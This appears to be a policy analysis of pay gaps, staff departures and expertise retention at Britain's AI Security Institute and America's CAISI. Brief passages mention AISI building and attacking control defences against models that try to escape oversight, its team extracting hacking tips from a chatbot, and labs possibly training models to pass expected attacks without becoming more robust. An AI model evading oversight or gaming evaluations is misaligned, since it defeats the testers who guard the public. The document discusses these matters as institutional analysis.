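Rising share prices can also help governments recruit. Someone who has sold shares for several million pounds may be happy to live on £145,000. But an institute may require its staff to give up shares in the companies it tests, and that can cost them more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the Times reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. The size of Hogarth's stake isn't public, but a $100,000 stake at the earlier valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the later one, before dilution from new share issues.

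### How to state the gap

The size of the gap depends on which forms of pay one counts. The example below compares an AISI researcher on £130,000 (Level 6) with the same person on £260,000 at a London lab. The lab's pension contribution (5%) and equity (£200,000 a year) are invented.

| What the comparison includes | AISI | Lab | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £130,000 | £260,000 | 2.0 | £130,000 |
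| Salary and pension | £151,600 | £273,000 | 1.8 | £121,400 |
| Salary, pension and equity at half value | £151,600 | £373,000 | 2.5 | £221,400 |
| Salary, pension and equity at full value | £151,600 | £473,000 | 3.1 | £321,400 |

The third row is for someone who values shares at half their official price because they cannot yet sell them. Two colleagues with identical offers could reasonably disagree about which row applies to them.

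A ratio is better for comparing pay across levels or currencies, but a difference shows how much it would cost to close the gap. Paying 100 technical staff £130,000 more each would cost £13 million a year before payroll taxes and pensions, about a fifth of AISI's £66 million budget. Matching the full package in the last row would cost £32 million, almost half the budget. The government could afford the £13 million, but it would be paying researchers more than it pays AISI's chief research officer, and the labs could raise their offers in response.

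The difference after tax matters more to the researcher. Income tax and national insurance take 47% of each extra pound at these salaries, so moving from £130,000 to £260,000 would add about £69,000 a year to take-home pay.

An average pay gap can hide the people whose decisions an institute could change by raising pay. Imagine an institute with 100 researchers who each earn £120,000. Ninety could earn £200,000 at an AI company, and the other ten could earn £2 million. The average gap is £260,000, but nobody faces a gap of that size. A raise of £40,000 would halve the gap for the ninety and hardly change it for the ten. To decide whether to offer the raise, managers need to know about the marginal hire, the person who would join or stay for slightly more money but not for the current salary.

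The same example shows how the measure can mislead. If the ten most sought-after researchers left, the average gap would fall from £260,000 to £80,000. The institute would appear more competitive because it had lost the people companies most wanted to hire.

### Evidence that public pay attracts better applicants

The best experimental evidence on government pay and recruitment comes from Mexico. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government programme that was hiring about 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The programme recruited at 106 sites and randomly assigned each to advertise a salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The random assignment allowed the economists to attribute differences between the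 two groups of applicants to pay.

The higher salary attracted people who scored better on the intelligence test, had earned about a fifth more in their previous jobs, and were no less interested in public service. It also raised the acceptance rate for job offers by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 43%. Taking applications and acceptances together, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that each 1% increase in pay raised the number of people willing to do the job by about 2%.

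Applying that 2% to AISI would be a mistake. The Mexican salaries were similar to or above what many applicants had been earning, and the experiment tested an increase of one-third. The same increase would take an AISI researcher from £130,000 to about £173,000, still far below £260,000. That raise might attract many people who were choosing between AISI and a university, but few who already had an offer from a lab. The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not whether better-paid agents did better work or stayed longer.

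The Mexican experiment's result on motivation may apply better to AISI. One objection to higher pay at AISI is that it would attract people who care less about the institute's purpose, and the experiment found no sign of such an effect. But Erika Deserranno found the opposite in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), an experiment on recruiting health promoters in Ugandan villages. Adverts that suggested higher earnings discouraged applicants with a strong wish to help others. The job was new, so people probably used the pay to guess what kind of work it was. Higher pay at AISI is less likely to mislead applicants in this way, because its work is well known among AI researchers and its pay would remain below the labs' even after a large increase.

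Research on British hospitals addresses more directly how a pay gap affects an organisation's work. In *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (2010), Carol Propper and John Van Reenen studied hospitals in England, where nurses' pay was almost the same everywhere but private-sector wages varied widely. Hospitals in high-wage areas therefore faced a larger pay gap. Where outside wages were 10% higher, about 7% more patients died after emergency admission for a heart attack. Hospitals in those areas also relied more on temporary agency nurses, who know a ward less well.

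This study was observational, though Propper and Van Reenen controlled for many other differences between areas. Its main lesson for AISI is that a fixed pay scale can harm a public service when outside pay rises, even if nothing inside the organisation changes.

### Why people stay for less money

AISI has experienced staff even though AI companies pay more. Its job adverts offer early responsibility, among other benefits. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when the Times visited in May 2026, and he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Another attraction is early access to several companies' models, since a lab's employees mostly see their own. However, the labs do not tell AISI how they train their best models, so a researcher who wants to study training would have a reason to leave even if AISI raised salaries.

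Some people also stay because of location. AISI is based in London and lets some staff work from government offices in other cities, including Edinburgh, Cardiff and Bristol. This matters a lot to someone whose family cannot move to California, but less than it did before several frontier labs opened offices in London.

There is some evidence from the labs that a sense of mission can outweigh pay. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its competitors with very large offers. OpenAI responded with bonuses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company refused to change its pay and told employees they were there for the mission. By his account, Anthropic lost two people to Meta and OpenAI lost several dozen.

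Amodei was speaking at an investors' conference and had reason to flatter his company. OpenAI was also larger than Anthropic, whose employees may have stayed partly because they expected their shares to rise. Still, the two companies seem to have lost very different numbers of employees to Meta, and the size of Meta's offers alone does not explain the difference.

Accounts of public-spirited staff at AISI have a similar weakness, because journalists who visit an institute meet the people who stayed. Some of those staff described their work to the Times as a "tour of duty", and AISI's early job adverts were for fixed terms or secondments of one to two years. With a pay gap of £130,000 a year, a researcher gives up £195,000 before tax over eighteen months at AISI, and £1.3 million over ten years. The gap may therefore affect when people leave more than whether they join.

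The pay gap is worth tracking because it may warn of departures, but it does not measure an institute's capability. The gap can widen or narrow with the labs' share prices while the institute's staff and their skills stay the same. An institute could learn more by recording how many candidates decline its offers, what the competing offers were, and how much more it would have had to pay to hire them. These figures would describe the marginal hire directly, and the institute could collect most of them by asking candidates.

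Employees can also lose their motivation while their pay stays the same. At least two senior employees resigned from OpenAI in early 2026, citing their principles, after the company agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. An Anthropic safety researcher left at about the same time, partly because the company had changed a safety policy. Governments face a similar risk when they change an institute's purpose. CAISI's researchers could once expect to publish their assessments, and the reported order to stop took away part of what had made a federal salary acceptable, a change that salary comparisons would not show.

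## Who has left the British and American institutes

The best-known people to leave AISI did not publicly blame low pay. Its chief scientist cited family reasons, its chief technology officer stepped back because of "personal circumstances", and its first director was promoted. At CAISI, political decisions seem to have mattered more than company offers. People are often tactful about why they leave, so their stated reasons are less reliable than their departure dates and destinations, which are easier to check.

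The table separates four kinds of departure: resignation, removal by the employer, promotion to a more senior post elsewhere in government, and partial departure, in which someone gives up a full-time post but keeps a formal position at the institute.

| Person and post | Joined | Left | Reason given | Next role | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott, director of AISI | 2023 | About September 2025 | Promotion | Interim head of AI policy in AISI's parent department | Promotion |
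| Jade Leung, chief technology officer of AISI | Around its founding | September 2026 | Personal circumstances | Vice-chair of AISI, part-time fellow at Stanford | Partial departure |
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of AISI | April 2024, from DeepMind | Announced in May 2026 | Family | Founder of a nonprofit, adviser to AISI | Resignation |
| Peter Wallich, risk adviser at AISI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Constellation Institute, a nonprofit | Unclear |
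| Elizabeth Kelly, director of the American institute | February 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear | Anthropic | Resignation |
| Collin Burns, chosen as director of CAISI | April 2026 | April 2026 | A "different direction" | Unclear | Removal |
| Chris Fall, director of CAISI | April 2026 | July 2026 | None | Unclear | Resignation, or end of an interim post |

These four people count as two, three or four leavers, depending on the definition. Civil service turnover figures would include Irving and probably Wallich, but not Ilott, who stayed in the same department. They would include Leung only if her new position is outside the civil service. A count of departures from AISI alone would also include Ilott.

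### Irving's reasons for joining and leaving

Irving is the most useful case because he explained both why he joined AISI and why he left. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he had worked on AI for ten years and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that very few senior researchers did the technical work behind policy. He also felt uneasy that safety research inside a lab helps speed up AI. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

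He left DeepMind in December 2023, travelled with his family, and started at AISI in April 2024, which shows that even a keen recruit can take months to arrive.

In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job to date. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to research alignment. He wrote that his original reasons for joining still held and that he would keep advising AISI. Nothing in the essay suggests that he left in protest or for better pay. As a continuing adviser who is helping AISI find his successor, he has good reason to be kind about it, but several of his remarks are specific enough to be informative anyway.

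When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical research and advise policymakers instead, because he thought the best safety work needed a company's models and computing power. He later called that view "a bad take". He came to think that the companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations could try others. Some projects are still easiest inside a company, such as those that need full access to a new model's internal workings.

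Irving added that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the government, and sometimes just because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit can offer the same independence without government pay scales or security vetting. AISI therefore competes for staff with nonprofits as well as frontier labs, and comparing its salaries with the labs' would not have predicted Irving's move.

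His job also changed a great deal in two years. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment, which he could hand to another specialist, and 80% on broad advice to most of the institute's research teams. A successor hired to match his original job description would be ready for only a small part of the work.

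Irving also says that when AISI began its research on control, no developer had protections against a model that tried to escape oversight. AISI's staff had to invent the defences themselves, with one team building them and another attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems, so testers can now study real defences. Someone who worked at AISI through that change would know which early results depended on the invented set-up, while a newcomer would have to work this out from old papers.

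Irving thought that the friction of working in government had eased over time because good results had earned AISI more freedom to do things differently. If so, people who left in 2024 may have faced more friction than he saw in 2026, and their turnover rate would be a poor predictor of later turnover. But he wrote before the government broke up AISI's parent department, which may have brought some of the friction back.

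Irving invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". The next month AISI advertised for a chief research officer. The timing suggests a connection, although the advertised post was broader than his, since its holder would run the institute jointly with the director.

### Leaders who left AISI by degrees

Ilott was AISI's founding director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, which was AISI's parent department at the time. He left the institute but gained authority over a wider area of AI policy.

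His replacement, Adam Beaumont, arrived from GCHQ around September 2025. Beaumont had held government posts since 2007, so he brought about 18 years of public service but had not worked at AISI before. Transformer expected him to strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies. An outsider who searched only for researchers arriving from companies would have missed expertise like his from elsewhere in the state.

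Beaumont was still interim director in June 2026. By the autumn, de Zoete and Burnikell had written to the prime minister as directors of AISI. If they replaced Beaumont, the institute had three sets of leaders in little more than a year. An interim director's departure is expected, so it is less alarming than a permanent director's. But each new director has to get to know the labs' executives, who decide whether AISI sees a model early.

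Leung left AISI in two stages. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) stated that she would split her time between 10 Downing Street and AISI. If she split it equally, AISI would have lost six and a half months of her work over the next 13 months, with no change in its headcount.

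At the end of September 2026 she gave up both jobs, which the Cabinet Office described as full-time, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

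AISI can still ask Leung for strategic advice, but a vice-chair does not normally direct research teams. In his tribute, Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain, which suggests how widely she had spread her time. AISI may therefore have lost much of its chief technology officer's attention well before she left the post, and a count of resignations would not show that loss.

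Less senior staff rarely get an official announcement when they leave. Wallich's move became public through GovInsider's interview *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, which was about a different subject. He had been a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, where he and a colleague developed training that reached more than 400 civil servants. At the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a programme for AI safety researchers.

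Wallich criticised public employment in Britain for rigid promotion structures, which he said can frustrate staff, and for lengthy clearance procedures, which can keep experts without a long history of British residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also thought that name-blind recruitment, in which assessors do not see who a candidate is, can make specialised talent harder to spot. He was describing government in general and did not say that any of these problems explained his own move, though they are plausible reasons for leaving. He also praised AISI for finding faster ways to hire specialists.

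His opinion is hard to reconcile with Irving's remark about declining friction, but both could be right, because a chief scientist can get an exception to a rule more easily than a mid-level adviser. AISI could check this by asking all departing staff the same few questions and comparing the answers by seniority.

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. Of the departures in the table, hers best fits the usual picture of an official moving to industry. But Kelly was a policy specialist, so the institute lost her knowledge of Washington and the AI companies but kept the researchers who ran its tests.

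In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute, by then renamed CAISI. Sources differ on what happened next. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in the process of joining. The Associated Press wrote that the director was hired and fired within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

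These accounts agree that officials, not Burns, made the decision. "Removal" is therefore a better description than "resignation", although MeriTalk counted him as one of two directors who had resigned in three months. It is less clear whether he belongs in a turnover rate. If he never formally started, CAISI's records might show neither an arrival nor a departure, and its statistics would omit the most disruptive change of leadership in the centre's history.

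The reason is also uncertain. A Commerce official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department wanted to go in a different direction. The Post's explanation is plausible because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

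If the Post was right, the White House rejected Burns for the kind of experience that an AI testing centre most needs. A measure such as the share of staff who recently worked at a frontier lab would have risen when Burns joined. Other researchers at Anthropic, and perhaps at any company that might quarrel with the administration, now have a reason to doubt that a federal job would last. Applications that CAISI never received because of this doubt can't be counted and wouldn't appear in departure figures.

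Fall directed the centre for three months. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. In July a Commerce spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop that he was stepping down. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details, and that he left just as the White House was relying more on the centre to judge which models were dangerous.

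The department has given two accounts of Fall's appointment. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited a department official who indicated that everyone had understood the job as interim from the start. In April, though, the department's spokesman had announced Fall to the Daily Signal as "the next Director" without calling the appointment temporary. Fall either left at the end of a planned term or resigned without explanation after three months. An unexplained resignation looks more likely, since departments have an obvious motive to describe a sudden departure as planned, but the evidence is thin.

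Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director only two weeks earlier, and he had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Bennet reported that Raman was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. In November, more than three months after becoming acting head, he was still running both the centre and NIST, which is many times larger.

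A change of director does not by itself reduce a centre's ability to test models. The testers remain, and Burns and Fall were there too briefly for much knowledge to leave with them. The damage is more likely to come from delaying decisions until there is a permanent director, such as which specialists to hire and which agreements to seek with labs. Staff may also leave because they do not know who will run the centre in six months. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had "experienced departures" but did not say how many, or whether they followed the changes of director.

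The reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House is also hard to classify. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, as CNA relayed. Nobody has published the officials' names. People who keep their jobs but report informally to a White House office have not left by any ordinary definition. If the three do move, a centre of 40 would lose 7.5% of its staff, but federal totals would not change.

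### Advisers who left the White House

Other well-known departures in 2026 involved people who shaped AI policy but never worked at either institute. Dean Ball, a former senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Axios in June that he was joining OpenAI. *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, to work on the company's policies for frontier AI and its internal governance. Ball said he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution and praised the concentration of talent at the company.

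When OpenAI hired Ball, it gained someone who understands how the White House makes decisions, but CAISI did not lose a tester. Ball had already left government, so OpenAI did not recruit him from the White House.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, and that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, also planned to leave. The Associated Press noted that Sacks and Krishnan were experts in technology investment, not in evaluating AI models. Their departures could change CAISI's political support, but they have little effect on the government's ability to test models.

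More than 100 former senior Biden officials have joined the AI industry, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, a data company with large defence contracts. Two of those at OpenAI had worked in the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories, and others had held posts in defence and national security.

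These numbers show where some officials went, but not whether companies lured them out of government. Political appointees normally lose their jobs when a new president takes over, so most of them would have left in January 2025 regardless of what OpenAI paid. The group also defines the AI industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbyists and investment firms, and it wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts.

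Neither the list nor DSIT's count of 148 leavers includes the total needed to calculate a turnover rate. Even with a total, the list would not give a rate for CAISI, because CAISI's researchers do not normally have to leave when the president does.

### Why a list of leavers does not give a turnover rate

The British and American governments' regular staff statistics don't list their AI institutes separately, so they contain no turnover rate for AISI or CAISI. A department might still release a figure in reply to a freedom-of-information request or a parliamentary question. Without one, a rate calculated from known departures may be unreliable.

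AISI's departure rate would depend almost entirely on the denominator. In the year or so to September 2026, its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist all left or announced that they would. Those three departures make a rate of 75% if the denominator is the four top technical and executive posts the institute had in June 2026, counting its research director, and 3% if it is 100 technical staff. The first figure shows instability at the top of AISI. The second is implausibly low for the whole staff, because it would be right only if no ordinary researcher left all year.

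Some ordinary researchers surely did leave, but the press seldom reports a 26-year-old engineer's move to a lab. Suppose an outsider finds four leavers in a year but doesn't know what share of the total they are. The true number is 5 if the search found 80% of leavers, and 40 if it found 10%. At an institute of 100 people, losing 5 a year would mean a very stable workforce, while losing 40 would mean one that replaces itself every two and a half years.

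A searcher could narrow this range with a method that ecologists use to count animals. It needs two separate lists of leavers, one perhaps from professional networking profiles and the other from news reports and farewell posts:

estimated leavers = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose the first list has 12 names and the second has 5, with 3 people on both. The second list then includes 3 of the 12 people on the first, or 25%. If it also includes 25% of everyone who left, then 20 people left in total.

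The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. That is probably false here, since well-known researchers tend to have both a public profile and press coverage. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Other people may be on neither list. Beaumont, for instance, had little online presence, as Transformer noted, and this is common among people who have worked in intelligence. AISI hires such people, so even a careful search of public profiles would miss some of its staff.

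Journalists are more interested in a move from AISI to Anthropic or OpenAI than in a move to a university or another government team. A list compiled from news reports will therefore exaggerate the share of leavers who go to labs, even if every entry is correct. Only one of the seven people in the table is known to have joined a frontier lab, but the group is too small, and has too many leaders, to show where researchers usually go.

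Lists of departures omit people who stay, which distorts any estimate of how long staff remain. Ilott stayed about 22 months, Kelly 12, Irving 25 up to his announcement, and Fall 3, an average of 15.5 months. Counting Burns's few days as zero lowers the average to 12.4. But Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, was still there in July 2026. His 27 months were longer than any of these stays, but the average excludes them because he had not left.

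## Whether expertise that moves is lost

An expert who resigns from an institute usually goes on working somewhere else. Whether the state has lost anything depends on whether one counts gains and losses for the institute, the whole government, or everyone who works on AI safety.

Expertise is lost to a group, such as the government or the wider field, when nobody in that group can use it any longer. It is transferred when it moves from the institute to another part of the same government, and diffused when it spreads to other organisations where it still serves the purpose for which the state built it. The same move can count differently depending on which group is considered. For example, a tester who joins a lab's safety team is a loss to the government but may be diffusion within the wider field.

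### Ten leavers on three ledgers

Suppose an institute has 100 experts and 10 of them leave in a year. Four join frontier labs, three go to other government agencies, two go to nonprofits and one leaves the field. The institute has kept 90% of its experts. The government has kept 93%, because three of the ten still work for it. The AI safety field has kept 99%, if all four people at the labs still work on safety.

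The next table shows what would happen if more people left in the same proportions.

| Experts who leave, out of 100 | Institute keeps | Government keeps | AI safety field keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 40 | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| 100 | 0% | 30% | 90% |

In the last row, the institute has no staff left, yet 90% of its former staff still work in the field. The widest ledger can hardly fall, because people who know how to test AI rarely give up that work, so it cannot be used to tell when an institute is failing. It is also the hardest to check, since someone would have to find out what each person who left for a lab does there. If two of the original four now make models more capable and do no safety work, the field has kept 97%, and an outsider could easily miss the difference.

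Anyone who excuses departures by counting experts across the whole field must also stop counting recruitment from within the field as a gain. If the institute replaces its ten leavers with ten safety researchers from labs, it has 100 experts again, but the field has gained nobody. By that reasoning, AISI achieved nothing by recruiting senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is hard to believe.

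The percentages cover the institute's original 100 people, not all of the government's experts. If the government employed 400 such experts, the seven who left government would be less than 2% of them. A minister could truthfully quote that figure while the government's only specialist testing team was falling apart.

A treasury that wants to know whether AISI was a good investment should count the benefit to nonprofits, and perhaps to labs, of people who learned their trade there. But whether AISI can test next month's model depends on the expertise the institute itself has now.

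### Tests for whether the state still has the expertise

A leaver's new employer is only a rough guide to whether the state can still use what they know. Four questions give a better answer:

- Can the government call on the person at short notice?
- May they use what they know?
- Is their knowledge current?
- To whom do they answer?

Governments sometimes need technical expertise within days. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that, within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical details of the Seoul Commitments right. These were safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. A government that first had to find a former employee, agree a contract and renew a security clearance would miss deadlines like these.

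The table applies the four questions to five common moves. The answers are typical ones, and individual cases will differ.

| Move | Available at short notice | Free to use what they know | Knowledge stays current | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a ministry | Yes, if the new manager agrees | Yes, subject to clearance | Only if they keep testing | Government |
| To a part-time advisory post | For advice, rarely for testing | Mostly | Depends on their main job | Government and often another employer |
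| To a nonprofit | By contract or goodwill | General skills only | Usually | The nonprofit's board |
| To a frontier lab | No | General skills only | Yes, mainly on one lab's models | The lab |
| Back to government after two years in a lab | Yes | Yes, except the lab's secrets | Yes, apart from the institute's newer methods | Government |

Expertise can fade even after a move to a ministry, which looks like the safest move. At the 20% annual depreciation used in the earlier examples, someone who stops testing models for two years keeps 64% of their current expertise. They may still do more good in the ministry than they did at the institute. A defence department buying AI systems, for instance, needs someone who can recognise a weak test. Even so, the move leaves the institute with a vacancy.

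Governments can also transfer a whole team. The British government launched the Incubator for AI, a unit that builds AI tools for public services, in November 2023 with 30 employees, and housed it jointly in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. After the 2024 election, the new government moved it to DSIT. The whole unit left the Cabinet Office but stayed within government. By September 2024 it had filled 43 of 70 planned posts (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). The unit still grew after the move, though the headcount doesn't show how many of the original 30 employees stayed.

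An adviser may give an institute much less time than their title suggests. Two days a month is about 24 days a year, or roughly 11% of a full-time job, which is enough to comment on a research plan but not to run a two-week test. Even so, it can be clear whom an adviser works for. While Leung divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, she reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The state still had all of her expertise then, although AISI had only part of it.

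Nonprofits are harder to classify. A government can pay one to do a study, and AISI already awards research grants. But the nonprofit can refuse, work for someone else or move to another country, and it may have less access to unreleased models than AISI does. Its independence also benefits the public because its staff can criticise both labs and ministers. Irving's plan to advise AISI while running a nonprofit fits two rows of the table, and gives AISI a much stronger claim on his help than on that of an ordinary former employee.

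An expert who moves to a frontier lab fails the tests of availability and allegiance, however current their knowledge is. They may be willing to explain their company's model to former colleagues, but the government would then get its information from the company it is supposed to examine. It founded the institutes partly to avoid that.

Someone who returns to the institute after two years in a lab may be more useful than before, because they know how a lab trains and tests its models and need less time than a new hire to learn the institute's methods. The government should count the return only when it happens, since most people who say they might come back have made no promise. Politics can also prevent a return. CAISI's chosen director lost the job within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

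A government could check the availability of former staff with a yearly drill. It would invent an urgent problem, contact everyone who had left the institute in the past three years, and record how many could start work within a week with the necessary clearance. If 5 of 30 could, it should count only those 5 in its reserve, however willing the others are to help.

### The case for diffusion

Supporters of diffusion make a bolder claim than that some expertise survives. They think an institute can lose people and leave the state better off. The argument needs three premises:

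1. Leavers go on using what they learned for the purpose for which the state trained them.
2. They keep in touch with former colleagues, so that knowledge or cooperation flows back.
3. What flows back is worth more to the state than what the institute lost.

The first premise is most plausible for people who join safety nonprofits. Irving plans to pursue several approaches to alignment at his nonprofit, and he thinks no single one is very likely to work. If he is right, it helps to have more organisations trying different ideas. The premise is less plausible for people who join labs. A former tester who builds a system to monitor AI agents is still doing what the state trained them to do, but one who improves a coding product may not be. Irving wrote that he'd had his "AI lab blinders on" when he underestimated independent research. A tester who joins a lab could also come to share its view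 of which problems matter.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from the semiconductor industry. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, studied 154 companies that designed or made chips. They searched about 42,000 patents for inventors who had worked for two of the companies and found 450 moves between 1980 and 1994. They then examined whether a company that had lost an inventor cited the new employer's patents more often over the next five years. American patents must list the earlier patents an invention builds on, so a citation is a rough record of one company using another's knowledge.

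Losing an inventor to a distant company raised a firm's citations of that company's patents by about 25%, for example from eight a year to ten. There was no significant increase when the two companies were in the same metropolitan area or the same foreign country. The calculation allowed for earlier citations, business alliances, similarity of technology and any inventors who had moved the other way.

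Corredoira and Rosenkopf offered two explanations. Former colleagues may keep talking to each other, or the people left behind may pay more attention to a company once a friend works there. Neighbouring companies already share suppliers, conferences and acquaintances, so one more connection adds little.

The finding is less certain than the 25% figure makes it appear. Two companies may cite each other more because their research is converging, which would also make their inventors more likely to move between them. To account for this, the study also compared each pair of companies with itself over time. Losing an inventor still raised citations in two of the three models, but all three gave at most weak evidence that distance matters. Patents are also public documents, so the study shows that companies made more use of published knowledge but not whether tacit knowledge came back too.

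Distance might make a former colleague at a frontier lab valuable to AISI, because its testers are in London and most of the labs have their headquarters in California. But AISI already exchanges test results with the labs and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These channels may make a personal contact redundant, as other channels seem to have done for neighbouring chip companies. CAISI, which has fewer staff and less settled leadership, might gain more from an extra contact.

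People who know both organisations can also help them work together. ESMT Berlin's *The upside of losing innovative employees to competitors* explains that scientists who move know what each employer can do and needs, so they can speed up partnership talks. A former AISI tester now at a lab could tell colleagues which files AISI needs and how long a proper test takes. That might save a few days before a release, which matters when the whole test lasts two weeks.

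The third premise has the least support. Corredoira and Rosenkopf did not measure whether companies profited from the knowledge that came back. They also described two studies that found the opposite result: Silicon Valley law firms were less likely to survive after partners left for other firms, and so were Dutch accounting firms that lost staff, particularly when people left in groups for a nearby rival. Corredoira and Rosenkopf thought the results differed because of what the leavers took. A client who follows a lawyer stops paying the old firm, whereas two companies can use the same idea at once.

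If a tester leaves AISI and takes a good method along, AISI can still use the method. But it may lose some of a lab's cooperation if the lab's security team trusted only that tester.

The formula from the second section shows how large the return would have to be. An institute that loses 10% of its expertise needs about 11% more of some other factor to stay as capable, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. If its access to models scored 0.8 before the departures, access would have to rise to about 0.89. The leavers could make that possible by persuading labs to share models earlier. But an institute that already has all the access it needs can't make up for lost staff this way.

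### Whether a lab is more like a client or a competitor

Research on law firms suggests that where an expert goes matters more than the fact that they left. In *Gone but not lost*, Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova (2008) studied patent attorneys who moved between law firms and large American companies. They expected a law firm to benefit when one of its attorneys joined a client, because the attorney would know whom to call when the company needed outside help. They expected no benefit when an attorney joined a rival firm, and thought the loss would be worst if the attorney had valuable relationships.

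The study covered 123 law firms and 109 Fortune 500 companies. A firm received significantly more of a client's work after the client hired one of the firm's attorneys, according to *Perhaps you should promote the poaching?* (2010), a blog post summarizing the study. Another blog post, *Law firms get more work from a law department*, quoted the finding that firms were also more likely to win new business from a prospective client that hired one of their lawyers.

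An AI lab is in some ways like a client of AISI, which gives it a list of vulnerabilities that the lab usually acts on. The Indian Express quoted Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on safeguards, as saying that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A former AISI tester working at OpenAI would know how to read such a report and whom to alert.

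But AISI doesn't get its income from labs. A law firm wants more work from its client, which is a gain almost by definition. AISI wants labs to give it early access and honest information and to fix the problems it finds, and it must remain willing to publish bad news. A former colleague inside the lab might help AISI get what it wants but make publishing bad news more awkward. The evidence on officials who join industry is relevant to that problem.

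The lab also competes with the institute for staff, so the usual warnings about losing employees to rivals apply. *Migration of key employees to competitors hinders organizational success* (2009), a report on research at Oklahoma State University, describes how departing employees take knowledge of their employer's routines, which rivals can then learn to counter. A lab that hired an AISI tester would learn how AISI chooses its attacks. The public would gain if the lab used that knowledge to remove whole classes of weakness. But if the lab trained its model to resist only the attacks AISI was likely to try, the model would do better on the next test without becoming harder for real attackers to exploit.

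An employee's departure, even to a competitor, can help the old employer by raising its reputation. *Let them go?* (2016) makes this argument about companies. Ambitious graduates may prefer an institute whose former staff get good jobs at Anthropic, and may accept lower pay for two years to join it. This helps recruitment but could shorten tenure, since it attracts people who already plan to leave.

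A lab may be best compared to a client for AISI's findings, a competitor for its staff and a supplier of the models it needs. The law-firm result should apply to a lab as a client and perhaps as a supplier, but not as a competitor. No study of AI institutes has tested this. A study could compare how early a lab shared its models before and after it hired a tester, but with so few labs and staff moves, a single political decision could obscure the effect.

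According to ITPro, Anthropic and OpenAI held new models back from AISI in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request. Some of AISI's senior staff had worked at OpenAI, and the American institute's first director worked at Anthropic by then. If the White House did ask the companies to wait, friendly former colleagues could not have given AISI the models in time.

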